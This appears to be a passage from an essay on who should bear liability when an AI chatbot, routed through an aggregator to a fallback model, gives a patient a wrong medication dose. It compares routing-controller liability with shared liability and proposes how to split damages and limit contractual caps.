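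Another option is to hold liable whoever controls the routing choice. This gives that company a reason to test fallbacks and to stop risky requests when no suitable model is available. It is also fair when an aggregator profits from choosing models while its customers accept all the risk. However, an aggregator could avoid liability by making customers tick a box next to every model, even if the customers had no way to judge the models. It might also switch off failover, leaving some patients without an answer when they needed one.

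Control over routing matters only if switching models changed the answer. If the usual model gives the same wrong dose when the firm replays the question, the switch didn't cause the injury. The fault then lies elsewhere, perhaps in the decision to let a chatbot answer such questions.

A third approach is shared liability, as in the Product Liability Directive. The patient can collect from one company, which then has to seek repayment from the others. This protects her if the clinic or firm goes bankrupt, and she doesn't need to know how routing works. It is expensive for the companies, though, and the liability limits in their contracts can mean that the company that made the mistake doesn't pay the final cost.

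Shared liability seems best for the patient, as long as the split among the companies depends on who made the bad choice. In the original example, the firm should pay most of the $400,000 because it could have avoided the risk for about $400 a year, and perhaps the clinic should pay some for not asking about outages. If the aggregator had ignored the firm's exclusions or hidden which model answered, it should pay most instead. The vendor should pay more if it knew about the confusion between days and weeks and didn't warn anyone.

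For that to work, a liability limit of 12 months' fees can't apply to physical injuries. OpenAI has agreed to an exception for negligent injury in its contract with the US government. Clinics and the small firms that supply them need this exception more, because one patient's injury claim could bankrupt them.
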